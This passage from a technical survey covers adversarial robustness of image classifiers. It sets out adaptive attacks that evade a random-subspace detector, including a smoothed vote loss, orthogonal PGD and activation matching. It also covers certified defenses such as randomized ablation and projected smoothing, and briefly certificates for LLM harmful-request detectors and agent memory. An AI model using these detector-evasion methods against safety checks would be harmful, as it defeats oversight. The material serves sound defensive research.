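The calculation above predicts the decline at higher dimensions, since larger subspaces agree even on fairly close comparisons. Drenkow and colleagues attribute it to the larger projections keeping too many of the fragile features, which also fits these figures.

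### An attacker who ignores the detector

Drenkow and colleagues call their threat model white-box because the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights. They argue that their results give an approximate lower bound on detection, since an attacker who knew less could not do better. But they did not design any of their attacks to account for the detector. Carlini and Wagner call an attacker who is unaware of the detector a zero-knowledge adversary, the weakest of the three kinds they consider. An attacker who also knows about the detector could do much better, so the results are not a lower bound for white-box attacks on the whole system.

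The noise attack generally gave the researchers their lowest AUC, and they suggest this is because it can't target the fragile features. An adaptive attacker who spread the changes more evenly over the features might therefore escape detection, though the attack might then be less effective. The researchers discuss this possibility but left it for future work. The evidence for the idea is mixed, because noise was the easiest attack to detect on mini-ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-161.

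A gap in the decision rule may be easier to exploit. The detector never compares the class selected in the subspaces with the network's label. If an attack moves the activations just across the network's decision boundary but leaves them closest to the original class's average in every subspace, the subspaces agree and the image passes. Requiring the subspaces to agree with the network's label as well would close this gap.

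### Adding agreement to the attack

Drenkow and colleagues list it as an advantage that their rule is not differentiable, since a count of votes has no useful gradient. An attacker can replace the count with a smooth version. For each subspace $m$, define

$$q_m(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|R_m(z(x)-\mu_c)\|_2^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\!\big(-\|R_m(z(x)-\mu_{c'})\|_2^2/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the nearest class dominates. To obtain the wrong label $t$ without triggering the detector, the attacker minimises

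$$L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)-\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log q_m(t\mid x+\delta)$$

within the perturbation budget. The first term changes the network's label, and the second moves the activations closest to the average for $t$ in every subspace. PGD can follow the gradient of both. Nobody seems to have published this attack on the random-subspace detector, but recent studies of other detectors use the same approach. *USAD* (2026) tests its detector with PGD that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, also study adaptive attacks on their detector, which likewise needs only clean data.

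The weight $\lambda$ can be hard to set. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that attacks on a weighted sum often use too much of the budget on one goal, and may produce an image that easily passes the detector but that the network still labels correctly. Their attack avoids this by working on one goal at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient whenever the network's label is not $t$, and the detector's gradient whenever it is. In the orthogonal version, each step also leaves out the component parallel to the other gradient, so that progress on one goal does not undo progress on the other.

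A defender could naturally respond by keeping the matrices secret or redrawing them for each image. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, point out that an attacker with a copy of a fixed detector can test images offline and submit only those that pass. Even if the detector catches 99.9% of attacks, a few thousand attempts should yield several that it misses. They therefore draw detectors at random from a large bank for each image. Each detector averages the activations of a small random set of neurons, which is in effect a projection to one dimension.

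Random draws prevent this offline selection, but an attacker can still target the activations $z(x)$, which are the same for every subspace. If the attacked image has the same activations as a clean image $x^*$ of another class, then $R\,z(x+\delta)=R\,z(x^*)$ for every matrix $R$. The subspaces then agree as they would on $x^*$, and the network also gives the label of $x^*$, because its final layer receives the same activations. An exact match is unlikely with a small perturbation, but the attacker only needs to move the activations clearly closer to one class average than to the others.

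### What adaptive attacks did to other detectors

Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of matching against a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to an image and flags it if the logits change too much. Its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD to match the logits of a clean image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Matching ten logits is easier than matching 512 activations. They also note that matching is hard on adversarially trained networks, so a subspace detector might work better on one of those.

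One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017 is quite similar to random subspaces. It classifies an image 30 times, each time switching off a different random selection of the network's units, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% of the examples from their first joint attack. They then summed the attack loss over several randomly thinned networks to push all of them towards the same wrong label, which succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large, although people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. Random subspaces should be easier to fool, because switching off units changes the activations, while Drenkow and colleagues' projections are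 all applied to the same activations.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four later detectors. One compares a network's predictions with those of a second network that receives a wavelet-transformed image. Its designers had reported a worst-case AUC of 0.95, similar to the results for random subspaces. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Bryniarski and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks on this detector from at most 9% to 93%. At a budget of 0.031, close to 8/255, their attacks on all four detectors succeeded every time.

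*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) reports the opposite result for a detector that combines several sub-detectors. When all the sub-detectors and the classifier were attacked jointly, most attempts failed because one perturbation could rarely fool them all. But the attack treated the whole system as a single function, and Bryniarski and colleagues' results show that a joint attack can fail where a better-organised one succeeds.

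In the closest recent test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026, *Learning to Verify*) attacked each detector through its own score. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Detector | AUC | Successful attacks accepted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier's highest probability | 0.027 | 99.4 |
| Scaled distance from class averages | 0.006 | 100.0 |
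| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 98.0 |
| Second network trained on adaptive attacks | 0.791 | 57.2 |

An AUC near zero means that almost every attacked image got a less suspicious score than the clean ones. The detector based on class averages is the most relevant here because random subspaces use the same kind of information. The attack on it simply moved the activations closer to the average for the wrong class.

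The second network in the last row starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on examples designed to fool both networks. Without that training, the detector's AUC fell to 0.010. Even with it, the detector accepted more than half of the successful $L_\infty$ attacks and 95.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 3.0. Drenkow and colleagues' detector is not trained against attacks, so under a direct attack it would more likely perform like the class-average detector than like this one.

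## Random subsets of pixels and provable guarantees

If each vote depends on only a few pixels, an attacker who alters a handful of pixels can't affect most of the votes, so robustness can be proved by counting the votes the attacker could affect. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gives such a proof for a method called randomised ablation. The proof covers every attack that alters at most a stated number of pixels, including white-box and adaptive attacks. Randomised ablation selects pixels, as Ho's random subspace method selects features, and the proof does not apply to the dense Gaussian projections of RP-Ensemble.

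### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Randomised ablation trains one network on images with most of their pixels removed. To classify a new image, the system keeps a random $s$ of its $d$ pixels, blanks the rest and records the network's label. It repeats this with many random subsets and outputs the most common label.

Suppose an attacker alters $r$ pixels, by any amount. A subset that contains none of them gives the network exactly the same input as before, so that vote can't change. Of the $\binom ds$ possible subsets, $\binom{d-r}{s}$ avoid the altered pixels. The attack therefore touches a share

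$$\Delta=1-\binom{d-r}{s}\Big/\binom ds .$$

At worst, every touched vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up. The leading class then loses a share $\Delta$ and the runner-up gains the same, so the lead shrinks by $2\Delta$. If the two classes have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the votes on the unaltered image, the prediction can't change when

$$p_1-p_2>2\Delta .$$

For an MNIST digit with $d=784$, $s=45$ and $r=8$, the attack touches about 38% of the subsets, so the lead must exceed 0.76. If only two classes receive votes, the leading one needs about 88% of them. With 12 altered pixels, the attack touches more than half of the subsets, so the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible even with a unanimous vote. No digit can therefore be certified against changes to more than 11 pixels at this setting. A smaller $s$ raises this limit but gives the network fewer pixels for recognising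 the digit.

The condition depends only on the vote shares, so it holds for any network and any method of finding the perturbation. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that it is essentially the best possible for the top label, because a larger certificate would be wrong for some network with the same vote shares.

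A deployed system has access only to the image it receives, which may already contain the attack. Because the argument is symmetric, if the lead on the received image exceeds $2\Delta$, the original image would have received the same label.

### Estimating the vote from a sample

A digit image has more than $10^{73}$ subsets of 45 pixels, so the system has to estimate the vote from a random sample. Levine and Feizi drew 1,000 subsets to identify the leading class and 10,000 more to calculate a 95% confidence lower limit on its share of the vote. They issued a certificate when that limit minus $\Delta$ was above one half, which in effect assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. With 10,000 samples, certifying eight pixels takes an observed share of about 88.4%, only slightly more than the 87.8% needed if the true share were known.

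At 95% confidence, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being too large. Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, and the median certificates did not change. Labelling an image also relies on sampling, so it too has a small chance of error. The system abstains when the vote is too close.

The confidence level assumes that the system draws its subsets independently of the attack. If it reused a list of 10,000 subsets that the attacker knew, the attacker could alter the pixels that appear in the most subsets. An average pixel would be in 574 of the subsets, but the most frequent one would be in around 650.

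### Certified results on images

The usual summary is the median certificate, the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of all test images are provably classified correctly. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results at several values of $s$.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Median certificate (pixels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 784 pixels | 20 | 90.29 | 3 |
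| | 45 | 96.72 | 8 |
| | 100 | 98.75 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 pixels | 25 | 68.41 | 6 |
| | 75 | 78.25 | 7 |
| | 150 | 85.22 | 4 |
| ImageNet, 50,176 pixels | 500 | 52.75 | 0 |
| | 1,000 | 61.00 | 16 |
| | 2,000 | 62.50 | 11 |

Keeping more pixels always improves clean accuracy, but beyond a certain point it weakens the certificate because each altered pixel appears in more subsets. On CIFAR-10, the setting with the best median certificate has a clean accuracy about 15 points below the 93.02% that the same network scores without ablation. The ImageNet median is low partly because the classifier mislabels so many images. Among the images it certified for the correct class with 1,000 pixels kept, the median was 33. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes more generally that a median captures only a small part of the curve of certified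 accuracy against budget.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the 45-pixel MNIST classifier with a query attack on 275 digits. The attack had to alter a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary convolutional network and 22 for the best earlier defence they list. The median number of pixels an attacker must change to fool their classifier is therefore probably between the proved 8 and the observed 31.

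Removing pixels works much better than adding noise against this kind of attack. Jia and colleagues compared three methods on 500 images from each dataset, including one that adds Gaussian noise to the whole image and one, by Guang-He Lee and colleagues, that replaces random values with other random values. The table gives the percentage of images that were both correctly labelled and certified for the stated number of pixels.

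| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | ImageNet, 5 pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | 11.8 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Random replacement | 18.8 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues' version | 74.6 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 60.8 |

With random replacement, the network can't distinguish original pixel values from replacements. Levine and Feizi mark removed pixels by encoding each grey value $v$ as the pair $(v,1-v)$ and a missing pixel as $(0,0)$, which differs from both black and white. For an example with ImageNet-sized images, they calculated that this ablation gives the network 116,168 bits of information about the original, compared with about 50,590 for random replacement with the same provable guarantee. The calculation treats all pixel values as equally likely, which is not true of photographs, but it shows why marking removed pixels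 helps.

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the attacker alters more pixels. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) tested ablation against attacks that alter 25 pixels. The best certified accuracy was 7.58% on MNIST, from a classifier with 32.44% clean accuracy, and 13.28% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, more than half the subsets contain at least one of the 25 altered pixels once $s$ exceeds 21, so the more accurate classifiers, which use larger $s$, couldn't certify anything.

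Exact verification checks an ordinary network directly, without voting. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels of an MNIST digit, too many to check one by one, so a verifier calculates limits on the network's outputs over many choices at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives tighter limits that made the leading exact verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks. Exact verification leaves clean accuracy unchanged but remains hard to scale to large networks.

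### Separate networks on separate pixels

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents a certified ensemble that is closer to RP-Ensemble. Each member is a separate network trained on its own group of pixels, and the groups don't overlap. One altered pixel therefore affects only one member and reduces the winning class's lead by at most two votes. If 40 of 60 members vote for "3" and 15 for "8", the lead is 25 votes, so no change to 12 pixels can overturn the result.

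This proof needs no sampling and has no chance of error. It also covers an attacker who alters the same few pixels in every training image, because those pixels still affect only the members that use them. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds with 115 members, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomised ablation with 100,000 samples.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's best median certificates were 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy at those settings was 87.2% and 62.4%. At a median of 10 pixels, clean accuracy was 96.1% and 75.0%, compared with 93.1% and 64.7% for Jia and colleagues' version of ablation. Part of the gain came from a run-off in which every member chooses between the two leading labels, so members that first voted for other labels still affect the result. The advantage persisted at 24 altered pixels on CIFAR-10, where 180 members gave 41.60% certified accuracy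 and ablation tuned for larger budgets gave 37.31%.

Giving each member regularly spaced pixels instead of random ones raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 points on MNIST, so random selection was not the reason for this success. The proof only requires that each pixel be used by only a few members, which a designer can arrange without randomness.

### Text and other data

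Limiting the attacker to changing a few elements suits text, where an attack may replace only a few words. RanMASK hides random words instead of pixels. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK had 91.1% accuracy and a median certificate of five words when 90% of the words were hidden. With 40% hidden, accuracy was 96.2% and the median certificate was one word. News topics are evidently easy to recognise from a few words, so this task tolerates much heavier ablation than CIFAR-10 does.

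Hiding words doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because these change the position of every later word. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead, which gives certificates against insertions, deletions and replacements. It deletes a larger share of longer texts, which usually have more redundant words. Compared with earlier certificates, the median number of altered texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000, an increase of that size would correspond to only about five more edits, because each further replacement multiplies the count by around a million.

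Search engines need a different guarantee, that editing a low-ranked document can't push it into the top results. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide one in *RobustMask* by hiding random words and taking a vote on which of two documents is more relevant. They report certifying more than 20% of the top-10 candidates against changes affecting up to 30% of a document's content, while standard measures of ranking quality fell by 1% to 2%.

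*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates for detectors of harmful requests to language models. For a detector based on GPT-4o that reads randomly altered copies of the request, the average certificate was 2.02 tokens (words or word pieces). This guarantee is small, because an attacker can usually change far more of a prompt than that. *SMSR* (2026) applies the same argument to the stored memories of language-model agents, where the attacker controls a limited number of entries.

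The votes can also help to locate an attack. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) scores each word based on how often the subsets containing it vote for the predicted label, reusing votes the system has already collected. Wang and Jia prove limits on how well an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the words responsible for the change out of the highest scores.

### Why the proof fails for dense projections

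A Gaussian matrix has no zero entries, so every projected value depends on every pixel. Altering one pixel changes the input to every member of RP-Ensemble, so the touched share $\Delta$ is 100%. The condition would then require a lead greater than 2, which is impossible no matter how many members are added or how often the matrices are redrawn.

Even with the sparse matrices in the Melbourne experiment, a member almost certainly depends on every pixel. Each projected value excludes a given pixel with probability 2/3, so a member with 64 such values excludes it completely with probability $(2/3)^{64}$, about five in a trillion. By contrast, a member that receives 64 randomly selected pixels of an MNIST digit excludes any given pixel 92% of the time.

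A dense member will often give a slightly changed input the same label, so changing one pixel may not fool it. But proving that the label never changes requires a limit on how strongly the network responds to small changes. Ordinary training does not provide such a limit, but the counting argument works without one.

### Adding noise after a projection

Randomised smoothing, which the CEAR ensemble uses for its certificates, provides such a limit by taking a vote over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Shifting the image slightly shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions still overlap heavily, so the vote shares can't change much. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the resulting certificate. The label can't change under any perturbation with an $L_2$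 length below

$$\rho=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice $p_1$ is a lower confidence limit on the leading class's share and $p_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. With $\sigma=0.25$ and shares of 99% and 1%, $\rho$ is 0.58.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, add the noise after a projection:

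1. Project the image onto its first $K$ principal components, using a matrix $U^{\top}$ with perpendicular rows of unit length.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the $K$ resulting values.
3. Map them back to pixel space and classify the reconstructed image.
4. Repeat with new noise and combine the outputs.

If the certificate in the projected space has radius $\rho$, the label can't change under any pixel perturbation $\delta$ with

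$$\|U^{\top}\delta\|_2\le\rho .$$

A perturbation $\delta$ perpendicular to all the kept components satisfies $U^{\top}\delta=0$, so it has no effect at any size. The certified region is therefore a cylinder, whereas an ordinary smoothing certificate gives a ball. In the discarded directions, the cylinder is limited only by the range of valid pixel values.

Pfrommer and colleagues compared the volumes of these regions. On CIFAR-10 with 450 components, the median certified volume was $10^{-3175}$, compared with $10^{-4377}$ for ordinary smoothing, and clean accuracy was 85.8% instead of 87.8%. On SVHN with 150 components, the volume was $10^{-1578}$, compared with $10^{-4280}$ for ordinary smoothing, and accuracy was 91.4% instead of 92.6%.

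Volume exaggerates the practical gain because these regions have 3,072 dimensions. Stretching a ball by a factor of 2.5 in every direction would increase its volume as much as projection did on CIFAR-10. The projection also enlarges the region only in the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the radius in the kept directions was similar to that of ordinary smoothing, so an attacker who perturbs the image in those directions faces about the same limit under either method.

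Their attack experiment suggests that many attackers would use the directions that projection keeps. They restricted PGD to the low-variance components of an undefended network's input, which hold the last 1% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and the last 5% on SVHN. The restricted attack needed roughly four times the $L_\infty$ budget to match the success rate of ordinary PGD. Projection provably removes a real weakness by discarding these components, but the easier attacks use the directions that remain.

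The theory applies to any projection matrix with orthonormal rows, not just principal components. With a Gaussian matrix $R$, the condition becomes $\|R\delta\|_2\le\rho$. Since $R$ can stretch a perturbation by a factor of about 4.5 for $k=64$ on MNIST, the guaranteed $L_2$ radius in pixel space is only about 22% of $\rho$. This figure is a calculation rather than a published result, and it assumes a single ensemble member with noise added after its projection.

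### A few pixels or all of them

Pixel subsets and Gaussian noise give certificates for very different perturbation budgets. The table compares the median ablation certificate for a CIFAR-10 image, which is seven pixels, with a Gaussian smoothing certificate of radius 0.58.

| Change to the image | $L_2$ length | Ablation, 7 pixels | Smoothing, radius 0.58 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | Covered | Not covered |
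| Seven pixels from black to white | 4.58 | Covered | Not covered |
| Every value by 2/255 | 0.43 | Not covered | Covered |
| Every value by 8/255 | 1.74 | Not covered | Not covered |

The first and last changes have almost the same Euclidean length, but ablation covers only the first. Changing every pixel, even slightly, alters every subset, so the counting argument gives no guarantee. Ablation therefore cannot certify robustness to the FGSM and PGD perturbations used to test RP-Ensemble.

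Training a network to resist small changes across the whole image may not protect it when an attacker alters only a few pixels. In a comparison that Levine and Feizi cite, their query attack fooled Mądry and colleagues' $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network by altering a median of 4 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. A few-pixel certificate is more useful when the attacker controls a few sensors or covers a small part of a scene with a sticker. Even then, a defence designed for the shape of the altered area can do better. For a 5 × 5 square on a CIFAR-10 image, Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble had 40.95% certified accuracy, while a method that assumes a single patch reached 59.95%.
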